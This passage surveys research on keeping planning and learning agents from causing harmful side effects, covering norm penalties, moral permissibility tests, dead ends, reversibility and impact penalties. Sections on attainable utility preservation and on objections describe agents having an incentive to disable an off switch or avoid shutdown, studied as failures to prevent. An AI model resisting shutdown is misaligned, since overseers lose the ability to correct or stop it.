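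Each norm is a temporal formula with a weight, and an automaton tracks whether the agent is obeying it. At every step the agent either follows the norm or suspends it. Suspending it freezes the automaton, as if the step had not happened, and adds the norm's weight to the total penalty. Penalties at step *t* are multiplied by 0.99ᵗ, so later violations count for less. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected total penalty. A softbot built this way could suspend the ban on deleting logs, incur the penalty, and still have a duty to notify the owner.

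They tested the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), don't interrupt people (5), avoid damage to itself (200), and don't injure people or let them come to harm (40,000). It handled three hazards differently:

- **A puddle that could damage the robot:** waiting three steps for it to evaporate costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² ≈ 2.97, and vacuuming it costs 200. The robot waits.
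- **Broken glass:** a person has a one-in-eight chance of walking in at each step, so leaving the glass for even one step costs about 5,001. The robot vacuums it and accepts the damage.
- **Broken glass, with a person nearby on the phone:** interrupting the call to warn them and then never cleaning up costs about 104. The robot does that.

Leaving the floor dirty forever accounts for 100 of that 104, since 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the discount factor were 0.996, it would account for 250, and the robot would vacuum up the glass. The choice therefore depends on the discount factor, which Kasenberg and Scheutz introduced to keep the totals finite, and they acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable. The time and memory the method needs also grow exponentially with the number of norms.

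### Testing a whole plan against an ethical principle

Another approach is to judge a finished plan. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, give each action and fact a positive, negative or zero moral value, and add up the values of the facts in the final state. Three of their tests are:

- **Utilitarian:** no reachable final state has a higher total.
- **Do no harm:** no bad fact in the final state would be absent if the agent had skipped some of the plan's actions.
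- **Double effect:** the plan contains no bad action, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, no bad fact is a means to the goal, and the final total is positive.

One test for whether a harm is a means is to delete it from the effects of the actions that cause it and run the plan again. If the plan no longer achieves the goal, the harm was a means.

They applied the tests to two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram is about to kill five people. In one, pulling a lever sends the tram onto a track where it kills one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a man in front of it. Each life is worth 1 if saved and −1 if lost, so both rescues total 4, compared with −4 for doing nothing. Deleting the one person's death from the lever plan still saves the five, so that death is a side effect. In the second version, the tram stops only because the man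 is on the track.

The thesis example gives a third pattern. Suppose it is worth 5 for the new text to have the right name, and the old text is worth 1 if readable and −1 if not. The destructive rename then totals 4, and backing up the old text before renaming totals 6.

| Plan | Utilitarian | Do no harm | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Push the man | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
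| Rename and lose the old thesis | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Back up, then rename | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The double-effect test permits the destructive rename because losing the old text doesn't help achieve the goal, and because the test doesn't require the agent to look for a better plan. It therefore offers little protection against carelessness, which is a softbot's most likely fault.

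Lindner and colleagues also worked out how hard the tests are to run. Checking for bad actions takes one pass through the plan. The do-no-harm and double-effect tests are co-NP-complete. A single combination of deleted actions can prove a violation, but ruling out all violations may require trying every combination, and a plan with 20 actions has over a million. The utilitarian test is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself, because the checker has to show that no plan leads to a better outcome.

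The do-no-harm test checks only the final state, so it permits a plan that deletes a file and later restores it, whereas a don't-disturb constraint forbids that plan. A modeller can make the test reject such plans by adding a fact that becomes true when harm occurs and stays true.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord put more weight on intentions. Two self-driving cars might both hit a dog to avoid a person, but if one of them has learned to like killing dogs, only the other satisfies the doctrine of double effect. Checking whether an agent satisfies the doctrine therefore requires knowing its intentions, which can't be determined from its actions alone. A STRIPS planner is easier to check because its intentions are explicit in its goal.

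They also sketched a simpler test of means for such planners, in which a fact is a means to a later effect if some earlier action in the plan needed that fact. Lindner and colleagues object that different actions can serve different parts of a goal. If a softbot has to close a colleague's session to install an update, and then prints a letter, the test would wrongly count the closed session as a means to printing the letter.

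### The house that would not evacuate

The double-effect rule can give a terrible answer even when it is applied correctly. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart home that had to respond to a fire at night. People's safety had a value of 10, and having the lights on had a value of −1 because lights use electricity. People could leave only if they could see, so having the lights on was a bad means to a good end. The rule forbids such means, so the house did not evacuate anyone.

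The system's developers couldn't agree on a remedy. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards modelling the electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on, which would make it a side effect of the evacuation. They doubt that asking people to approve the values would have prevented the mistake, since each value looks reasonable on its own.

They recommend checking separately that the program applies its principles correctly and that the principles give the right answer in particular scenarios. For the first check, they used a model checker on a robot governed by Asimov's laws and verified that it broke the third law only when every alternative broke the first or second. For the second, they tested an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing, with harm to people ranked as worst, then harm to animals, damage to itself and damage to property. The checker confirmed that the aircraft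 would land on a public road only if no empty field was available.

### Hard limits or prices

The argument for giving each violation a penalty is that some norms are impossible to obey all the time. The vacuum robot can't keep every room clean, because people make new messes and it has to recharge. Every policy therefore has zero probability of perfect obedience, so a planner that only maximises that probability rates never cleaning as highly as any other policy.

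But if violating a norm only adds a numerical penalty, the agent may violate it to avoid a larger one. With Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights, a 0.4% chance of injuring someone carries an expected penalty of 160, so the robot would take that risk to avoid damage to itself with a penalty of 200. A strict ranking would prevent this, but it would let tiny risks decide most choices, as with Asimov's laws. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest strict rankings for future work.

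When outcomes are predictable, a ranking seems the better choice, as long as it also covers what the agent should do after a violation. A planner could compare plans first by whether they delete any logs, then by whether they notify the owner, and then by effort. An agent that had already deleted logs would still have a reason to notify the owner.

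## Dead ends and reversible actions

A softbot can't restore deleted logs by telling the owner about them, so it would do better to know in advance which actions it can't undo. Planning researchers have approached this by studying dead ends, which are states from which an agent can no longer reach its goal, and reversibility, which is whether an agent can return to the state it was in before it acted.

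### When the goal is out of reach

A dead end is a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024) gives an example from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them. Once a box is in the wrong corner, the player can't win but can still push the other boxes. A planner can likewise waste time searching thousands of states that all follow from one mistake.

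Recognising every dead end is as hard as planning itself. A state *s* is a dead end exactly when the planning problem ⟨F, s, A, G⟩ has no plan. A program that recognised every dead end could therefore test the initial state of any planning problem to decide whether the problem is solvable. Deciding solvability is PSPACE-complete, and every known method for it can take exponential time. Practical detectors recognise only some dead ends.

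The simplest detectors ignore delete lists. Facts then only accumulate, so the planner can quickly list every fact that could become true. If part of the goal isn't among them, the state is a dead end. For example, if the goal includes readable(O) and the softbot has already destroyed the old thesis, O, no action can add readable(O), so the planner recognises the dead end at once.

Suppose the softbot has to archive a thesis and a log file, each on its own blank tape, but has only one. A planner that ignores deletions treats the tape as blank even after the first file is archived, so it fails to detect the dead end. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* describes a similar mistake at an airport. Two planes block each other, but in the simplified problem they can move past each other because the space between them stays free. If other planes can still move, the planner may search for a long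 time before it detects the deadlock.

A planner can solve the tape problem by tracking pairs of facts. The second archiving step needs a blank tape while the first file is already on tape, and no action can make both true. Tracking larger combinations reveals more dead ends, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 1,000 facts, there are about half a million pairs and 166 million triples.

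Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2016) let the planner learn which combinations of facts its dead-end detector should consider. If the planner has searched everything that can follow from a state without finding the goal, that state is a dead end the detector missed. The planner then works out which combinations would have identified it and adds them to the detector, which can then recognise similar states elsewhere. This method suits problems with limited resources, where dead ends are common.

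### Traps and unreliable detectors

A planner can also look for dead ends before it starts searching. *Traps, Invariants, and Dead-Ends* (Lipovetzky, Muise and Geffner, 2016) does this with traps, which it defines as conditions that stay true once they become true. In Sokoban, a box being against an outer wall is a trap, because the box can slide along the wall but never leave it. If the box has to reach a square away from that wall, every state in the trap is a dead end. Steinmetz and colleagues later adapted traps for use with avoid conditions.

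Lipovetzky and colleagues compute traps from combinations of up to *k* facts. The computation grows exponentially with *k*, but the planner does it only once, whereas it has to repeat the tests for single facts and pairs during the search. *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency* describes another method with a parameter *k*. This method runs in polynomial time for any fixed *k* but can't detect every unsolvable problem.

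Some detectors make the opposite mistake and reject states from which the goal is still reachable. *The Fast Downward Planning System* describes a planner that uses such a detector because these errors are rare. If every remaining state looks like a dead end, the planner runs a reliable check before it reports that the problem is unsolvable. A softbot needs a similar check before it tells a user that it can't carry out an order.

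When effects are uncertain, a state is a dead end if it has no strong-cyclic plan. PR2, a planner by Muise and colleagues, learns from these dead ends too. When it finds one, it looks for a smaller set of facts that still rules out success. It then uses regression to work out when each action might lead to those facts, and bans the action in those circumstances. It also abandons any part of the current search that the new ban affects.

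### When every plan carries some risk

Sometimes an agent can't avoid all risk of a dead end. Probabilistic planners usually minimise the expected cost of reaching the goal, but if every policy might fail to reach it, every policy has an infinite expected cost. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) considers two remedies. One gives dead ends a finite penalty. The other maximises the probability of reaching the goal and uses cost only to break ties.

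Suppose a softbot can copy a thesis at a cost of 1 with a 5% risk of losing it, or at a cost of 20 with a 1% risk. If losing the thesis carries a penalty of D, the expected total costs are 1 + 0.05D and 20 + 0.01D, so the safer method is better only if D is more than 475. Under the second remedy, the safer method is better whatever its cost.

The second remedy would let Friday, the scheduling agent, distinguish a remote risk from a near-certain violation, but it has the usual drawback of a strict ranking.

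Outside events can also turn an acceptable state into a dead end while the agent is working. Lukáš Chrpa and colleagues have studied plans that move between safe states, where no outside events can lead to a dead end while the agent waits. Between safe states, the planner keeps the agent's exposure short or chooses actions that events can't disrupt.

Suppose a softbot has to replace a configuration file on a server that could restart at any moment, and the server won't start without the file. If the softbot deletes the old file before putting the new one in place, a restart in between locks the softbot out. It can avoid this by saving the new file under a temporary name and then renaming it over the old one. Unix renames are atomic, so the server always has a complete configuration file.

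### An undo that destroys something

Reversibility is defined without reference to a goal. *Undoing the effects of action sequences* (Eiter, Erdem and Faber, 2008) studies how an agent can return to the state it was in before a series of actions. This helps the agent recover when a plan goes wrong, and distinguishes steps it can undo from "committed choices". In *On Reversing Actions*, the same researchers explain that reversing actions differs from ordinary planning because the agent generally doesn't know which state it has to return to.

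Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, developed a general framework. If γ(s, a) is the result of taking action *a* in state *s*, then a plan π undoes the action when

γ(γ(s, a), π) = s

There are several kinds of reversibility:

- **Reversible in a set of states:** every state in the set where the agent can take the action has a plan that undoes it.
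- **Universally reversible:** the same is true of every state where the agent can take the action.
- **Uniformly reversible:** one plan undoes the action in all the states under consideration.
- **Universally irreversible:** no state has a plan that undoes the action.

Let *r* mean that a user's group can read paper.tex. The command `chmod g+r paper.tex` adds *r*, and `chmod g-r paper.tex` deletes it, so the second command looks like an undo for the first. Whether it works depends on the starting state:

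| *r* at the start | After adding *r* | After deleting *r* |
|---|---|---|
| False | True | False, as before |
| True | True | False, so the group has lost its access |

If *r* was already true, the first command changed nothing and the correct undo is to do nothing. The action is universally reversible, because each starting state has an undo. It isn't uniformly reversible, because both starting states lead to the same state and no single plan can return from there to both.

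A softbot that didn't check the permission beforehand can't tell which undo to use. It could record the old value first. A goal labelled *initially* in the softbot language SADL would require this. Or the designer could allow the action only when *r* is false, so that deleting *r* would always be the correct undo.

Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021) proved a more general result in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*. It applies when every variable has at least two possible values and an action changes only variables in its own precondition. Such an action is universally and uniformly reversible if and only if it has an undo plan that uses only the variables in that precondition. A plan that relied on or changed any other variable would fail in some states, as the undo for *r* does.

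This makes the search much smaller, because the planner can ignore the rest of the world. To undo a truck's journey from A to B on one-way roads, it needs to consider only the truck's location. If roads lead from B to C and from C to A, the truck can return through C. If trucks can enter only empty locations, driving from A to B is uniformly reversible only in states where C is empty, because the return route passes through it.

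### Long undos and partial ones

An undo plan can also include observations and choose its next actions based on the results. *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) finds such plans for actions that have no uniform undo. One example is switching off a satellite's instrument. Switching it on again wipes its calibration, so the satellite has to turn to a calibration target, recalibrate and turn back to its earlier direction. The planner took more than four minutes to find a plan with 20 actions and six observations.

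They also defined a weaker property, rectifiability, which requires the agent to make every previously true fact true again but allows additional facts to be true. This resembles a restore constraint on every true fact. They reasoned that extra facts can't make the goal harder to reach if goals and preconditions never require a fact to be false.

Treating a state as at least as good as another if it contains all the same facts is sensible when only the goal matters, but it can be a poor test for harm. If a softbot makes a private file public and the model represents this by adding public(f), the new state counts as at least as good as the old one, even though the file's owner would consider it worse.

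### Windows, doors and uncertain effects

*Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) extended these definitions to actions with uncertain effects. An action is weakly reversible if every outcome has some chance of leading back to the original state. It is strongly reversible if a policy is certain to return there, assuming fairness.

In one example, an agent airs a room by opening a door and a window. Closing the window might break it, and a broken window can't be repaired, so opening the window is only weakly reversible. If the window breaks only in a draught, and both the door and the window were closed at the start, the agent can shut the door first and then close the window safely, so airing the room is strongly reversible.

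### Why testing reversibility is hard

Testing whether an action is reversible is at least as hard as planning. The proof adds a blank state to any planning problem, along with a start action that turns the blank state into the initial state and an end action that turns any goal state back into the blank state. The start action is then reversible only if a plan leads from the initial state to the goal. A program that tests reversibility could therefore decide whether a given planning problem has a solution.

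Med, Morak and colleagues (2025), in *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility*, worked out the complexity for uncertain effects. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (2026), did the same for general action descriptions such as "rename file *f*":

| Kind of reversibility | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Predictable effects | PSPACE-complete |
| Uncertain effects, weak | PSPACE-complete |
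| Uncertain effects, strong | EXPTIME-complete |
| Uncertain effects, strong and uniform | Between EXPTIME and NEXPTIME |
| General descriptions, fixed set of objects | EXPSPACE-complete |
| General descriptions, any set of objects | Undecidable |
| General descriptions, universal and uniform | PSPACE-complete |

EXPTIME-complete problems need exponential time in the worst case, and EXPSPACE-complete ones need exponential memory. The undecidable case arises because a user can specify the relevant states with any sentence of first-order logic. The last row is encouraging for softbots because a designer could test a command's general description once and apply the result to every file.

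### How many actions are reversible?

Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, tested 1,871 actions from the 20 groups of planning problems that Med and colleagues had used. They looked for a single policy that would undo an action in every state:

| Result | Actions |
|---|---|
| Certain to undo the action, with a limit on the cost | 383 |
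| Certain to undo the action eventually, with no limit on the cost | 506 |
| Might undo the action, but no policy found that is certain to | 11 |
| Universally irreversible | 158 |
| Not settled | 813 |

About 48% of the actions were at least weakly reversible and 8% were irreversible, but a few large groups dominate these totals. Of the 506 actions in the second row, 504 came from one air travel problem. When Med and colleagues gave each group equal weight, about 35% of actions were weakly reversible and 33% were irreversible.

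Many actions were left unsettled partly because the test is strict. In 693 cases, the action changed a variable that its precondition didn't mention, as `chmod` does with *r*, so no single policy could be certain to undo it in every state. Many of those actions may still be reversible in each individual state.

Daum and colleagues tested rectifiability in 35 groups of problems with predictable effects. In nine groups, a single further action could make up for any action. In 17 others, they proved that many actions weren't rectifiable in some states, although some of those states could never occur.

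Cloud computing is a better test than puzzles of Weld and Etzioni's remark that most software actions are reversible, because administrators can manage virtual machines and disks only through a fixed set of operations. According to a checker by Weber and colleagues, all but one of 35 operations from Amazon's cloud service can be undone. Daum and colleagues later ran similar tests with a stronger guarantee of correctness.

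This supports the 1994 remark, but the model covered only the status, connections and attributes of each resource. Restoring those doesn't necessarily restore the data on a disk.

### Reversible at what price?

Canonaco and colleagues argue that an agent also needs to know the cost of undoing an action. In their example, most of a shopping agent's actions have a cost of 1, but returning an item has a cost of 10. Adding an item to the cart is easy to undo, because removing it has a cost of 1. If the item sells out first, searching again also has a cost of 1.

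Reversing an order means getting the item back into the cart. If the item hasn't shipped, the agent can cancel the order, search again and add the item, for a total action cost of 3. If it has shipped, the total is at least 12. Adding the item may fail repeatedly, so the cost has no upper limit, even though fairness guarantees eventual success. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent ask a person before taking an action whose reversal cost has no acceptable upper limit.

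A limit on how hard an action may be to undo has to cover the worst case. An undo that is easy only when everything goes well doesn't help someone whose order has already shipped. The designer must also decide what counts toward the limit, because the agent's own effort may be much smaller than the inconvenience to other people.

### Harmless to the goal

If an agent can still reach its goal, a reversible action can't lead it to a dead end, because the agent could undo the action and try something else. An irreversible action may lead to one. Daum and colleagues mention a spacecraft controller that was allowed irreversible actions only for repairing failures, which is a cautious rule when engineers can't check every consequence.

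The thesis example shows why dead-end detection isn't enough to prevent harm. The one-step rename is irreversible, but it achieves the goal, so even a perfect dead-end detector would allow it.

A reversibility test would flag the rename even if no one had listed the old text as something to protect, provided the model included that text. But it would also flag breaking an egg for an omelette or deleting a useless core dump. Researchers in reinforcement learning later faced a similar problem when they penalised agents for making states unreachable.

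Reversibility would be more useful for choosing between plans that achieve the same goal. With a reversibility test, Weld and Etzioni's two-phase planner could have chosen zcat over uncompress in its first phase. It would still need a restore constraint to make it clean up after reversible actions, because the test checks whether an action can be undone but doesn't require the planner to undo it.

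Some harm also remains after an action is completely undone. Restoring a private file's permissions can return every fluent in the model to its old value, but anyone who read the file in the meantime still knows its contents.

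## Side-effect penalties in reinforcement learning, from 2016

Like a classical goal, a reward function can omit something the user wants kept, such as an old thesis. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) restated this problem for agents that learn to maximise reward. Its example is a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward depends only on the box.

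Subtracting reward for breaking the vase would not protect everything else in the room, such as sockets the robot could short-circuit and walls it could damage. Amodei and colleagues argue that the designer really wants something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". They wanted a general measure of disruption so that users would not have to write such constraints down, as Weld and Etzioni had asked them to do.

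"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) mentions Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper in one sentence near the end, in a list of other calls for safety research. That sentence describes a proposal to formalise Asimov's First Law, mainly for classical planning, but doesn't mention the don't-disturb and restore constraints. The three best-known side-effect penalties that followed came from papers that don't cite Weld and Etzioni.

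### Reward minus a price for change

The simplest penalty is the distance between the current state and the starting state. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent with this penalty would resist all change, including changes caused by natural processes and people's actions. They suggested comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had stayed passive. That has problems too, because doing nothing isn't always passive, as when a robot suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box.

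Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, put such proposals into a general form. At each step the agent receives

r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b)

Here r(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, s′ is the resulting state, and *b* is the baseline. The function *d* measures how far s′ deviates from the baseline, and β scales the penalty for deviating.

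A hard limit on irreversible change would rule out jobs such as making an omelette, so the method uses a penalty instead. With a suitable penalty weight β, the agent would break eggs for a large reward but wouldn't break a vase to save a few steps.

### Three baselines

The baseline can be the starting state, or the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted (inaction). A third choice, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment.

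Krakovna and colleagues tested side-effect penalties in small worlds with a conveyor belt. In one, the belt carries sushi to a diner while the agent walks to a goal. In another, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end, and the agent earns its reward by taking the vase off the belt.

Suppose each task is worth 50 and lasts 20 steps. For the starting-state and inaction baselines, the agent pays 2 for every step in which the sushi or vase differs from the baseline. Only two things count: whether the diner has eaten the sushi, and whether the vase is broken. If the agent leaves the belt alone, either event happens at step 3. If it takes the vase off and puts it back, the vase breaks at step 5. With the stepwise baseline, the agent pays 2 once for each action that changes the outcome. The totals are:

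| Baseline | Leave the sushi | Take the sushi away | Keep the vase safe | Put the vase back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 14 | 50 | 50 | 18 |
| Inaction | 50 | 14 | 14 | 46 |
| Stepwise inaction | 50 | 48 | 48 | 46 |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent does better by taking the diner's food. This interference occurs because the sushi was uneaten at the start, so the agent receives a penalty of 2 × 18 = 36 for letting the diner eat.

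With the inaction baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 36 for keeping the vase intact, because the vase would have broken without the agent. It therefore does better by collecting its reward for saving the vase and then letting it break, a behaviour called offsetting. Only the stepwise baseline makes the sensible choice the better one in both worlds.

In the experiments, penalties sensitive to the size of an effect produced interference with the starting-state baseline, and several produced offsetting with the inaction baseline. A penalty for irreversible losses only did not produce offsetting. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent had nothing to offset.

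The stepwise baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the baseline misses the damage. The agent therefore predicts what would happen if it acted now and then did nothing, and compares that with what would happen if it did nothing from now on.

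### Counting the states that are out of reach

The agent also needs a way to measure deviation. Let R(x; y) be the expected value of γᴺ under the best policy for reaching state *y* from state *x*, where N is the number of steps and γ is at most 1. When γ = 1, R is the probability of ever reaching *y*.

An obvious penalty is 1 − R(s; b), the difficulty of returning to the baseline. But any irreversible action brings it to its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead:

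d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every state *x*, and |S| is the number of states, so the penalty is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach a state.

Relative reachability was tested against a simpler penalty in a world where the agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box into a corner is quicker, but it gets stuck there. Pushing it sideways leaves it movable, although the agent can't restore the exact starting state in either case. Relative reachability led the agent to push the box sideways, but the simpler penalty did not.

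The measure can penalize each further irreversible loss less than the one before. Suppose a directory holds ten files, each of which either exists or has been permanently deleted, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. With γ = 1, deleting one file makes 512 states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Deleting a second adds 0.25, and deleting the tenth adds less than 0.001. The penalty is also the same whether the deleted file is a core dump or a thesis. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback.

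### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured deviation with a set of extra reward functions. In their method, attainable utility preservation, Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect from the *i*th extra function if it took action *a* and then pursued that function as well as possible. Doing nothing is written ∅. The agent maximises

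R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The reasoning is that spilt paint makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including one the designer forgot to specify. The extra functions can even be random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 but found that five were enough.

The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose someone has pressed an agent's off switch and the agent is about to shut down. Disabling the switch would increase the agent's ability to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so.

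They compared versions of the method in five gridworlds, small worlds made of squares. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, breaking a vase it had rescued, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone:

| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
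| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, gains and losses | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass every test too if it used a stepwise baseline and penalized gains in reachability as well as losses. The results are therefore better evidence for those two choices than for using reward functions. The version that passed every test also had a perfect model of its world, and a version that learned without one failed the off-switch test.

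*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. An agent can disturb a pattern just by walking past. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) based its penalty on a single extra reward function, produced by a neural network trained on random exploration. In four SafeLife tasks, side effects fell to about 28%, 39%, 63% and 75% of those caused by an agent without the penalty. The penalized agent earned more task reward in two tasks, about the same in one and less in one.

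They also tried penalizing the agent for distance from the starting state. In two tasks where little changed on its own, this penalty limited side effects better than their own method, but the agent earned less reward. In the task where new cells kept appearing, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

### Tasks the agent might get next

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, looked for a firmer theoretical basis. Side effects matter, they argued, because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. An agent that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. They add this reward to the reward for the current task:

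β · D(s) · Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is *i*, and Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps needed to complete task *i* from *s*. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then. In the experiments, every state was equally likely to be the next goal.

This reward alone would encourage the agent to take the diner's sushi. Suppose the next task is equally likely to require the sushi to be eaten or uneaten, and γ = 0.99. If the diner eats it, only one task remains possible, and the sum is 0.5. If the agent keeps it uneaten, both remain possible, and the sum is 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.995.

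Krakovna and colleagues used this kind of case to define interference formally. An incentive to interfere exists if, when the agent has no current task, some policy earns more of the extra reward than the baseline policy does.

Krakovna and colleagues' remedy adds an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy. When effects are predictable, the lower of the two agents' values replaces Vᵢ(s). The reference agent can't make eaten sushi uneaten, so that task now adds nothing to the reward. Taking the sushi gives 0.495 and leaving it gives 0.5. The researchers proved that the remedy removes the incentive whenever effects are predictable.

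They ran the baseline from the start of the task, because an agent using the stepwise version can miss a chance to prevent harm. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Under the stepwise version, the agent is penalized for the future breakage as soon as it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. But a baseline that runs from the start can encourage bad offsetting.

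An exact version caused no side effects or interference in the four worlds where it could run. In the largest world, with three boxes and three coins, it ran out of memory. A neural approximation caused about one side effect per attempt there, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to the start also caused three, because collecting a coin already made returning impossible.

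### Asking people which changes matter

Unlike these measures, a method that Zhang, Durfee and Singh published in 2018 depends on what people think of a particular change. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein explain how it works in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022). The agent treats every feature it is unsure about as locked and looks for a policy that leaves them all unchanged. If there is none, it asks a person about a few of them, choosing questions that limit the worst-case regret. In a later version, the agent stops if it can't avoid side effects.

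Locking a feature is much like setting a don't-disturb constraint, except that a person can grant exceptions, for example for a useless core dump.

Saisubramanian and colleagues considered side effects that the agent's model leaves out. In their example, a robot pushes a box across a rug without knowing that this dirties the rug. The robot learns about the damage from human corrections, approvals or demonstrations, or by exploring. It then uses that feedback to predict penalties elsewhere and plans again.

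The task still comes first, but the user sets a slack, the amount of task performance they would give up to avoid damage. If the quickest route takes ten minutes and the slack is two, the robot chooses the least damaging route that takes no more than twelve. This is close to Weld and Etzioni's ranking of goals above tidiness. The method is better suited to minor harms, such as a dirty rug, than to serious ones, such as a lost thesis, and Saisubramanian and colleagues limited it to harms that are not catastrophic.

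Some harms build up over many actions. In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians. A passenger might accept this once but not at every puddle, so a fixed penalty per puddle wouldn't capture this preference. Their system learns from examples to classify whole journeys by the harm they cause, then limits the expected frequency of each class.

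### Objections and replies

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reviewed the penalties and found problems with each part of the formula.

Doing nothing is a poor baseline for an agent driving on a motorway. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that on a winding road the default outcome is always a crash, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. In 2020 they replied that a baseline needn't be safe, because its purpose is to identify outcomes the agent didn't cause. That reasoning works for a robot standing near a conveyor belt, but not for a driver, who causes the crash by letting go of the wheel.

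Offsetting raises a different problem, because the agent should close the door but not break the rescued vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggested allowing all offsetting but continuing to reward the agent while the task stays complete. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans object that a large continuing reward could outweigh harm done during that time, that some tasks have no end state, and that the agent would gain by avoiding shutdown. They propose using a map of causes and effects to protect the consequences of achieving the goal, while letting the agent undo its other effects. A restore constraint already protects changes that the goal logically implies, but not their further consequences.

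A penalty can also keep an agent from acting. In a chaotic environment, even a small movement can change the weather, so every action seems to have a large impact. Lowering the penalty lets the agent move, but also reduces the penalty for real damage. Describing the world in less detail may help. Another idea is to compare probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular futures, but the reviewers knew of no working version.

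The most serious objection is that a large change isn't necessarily a bad one. A chemical plant's controller that is penalized for the mass of waste it releases may choose a process that emits a little toxic waste over one that emits a lot of harmless oxygen. The penalty could also discourage it from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. Turner and colleagues' extra reward functions could express these differences, but someone would then have to specify what matters, which the penalties were meant to avoid.

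Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. But the useful range may be so narrow that the designer skips over it. Suppose doing nothing scores 0, a careful plan earns 9 with an impact of 8, and a careless plan earns 10 with an impact of 9. The agent chooses the careful plan only when λ is between 1 and 1.125. A designer who tries 2, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.8 gets three agents that do nothing and then a careless one.

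In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna was unsure whether it would still be useful to measure impact if agents could learn people's preferences directly. She thought, though, that a separate term for low impact might make a learned reward function easier to interpret.

### Penalties in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the same basic designs. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) describes an agent with the stepwise baseline, chosen because it doesn't penalize inaction and penalizes each effect only once. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents, using scores from several overseers and adjusting λ after each observed success or failure.

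Specifying what matters is still difficult. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which a safe reward function must contain a prohibitive amount of information about the true reward function.

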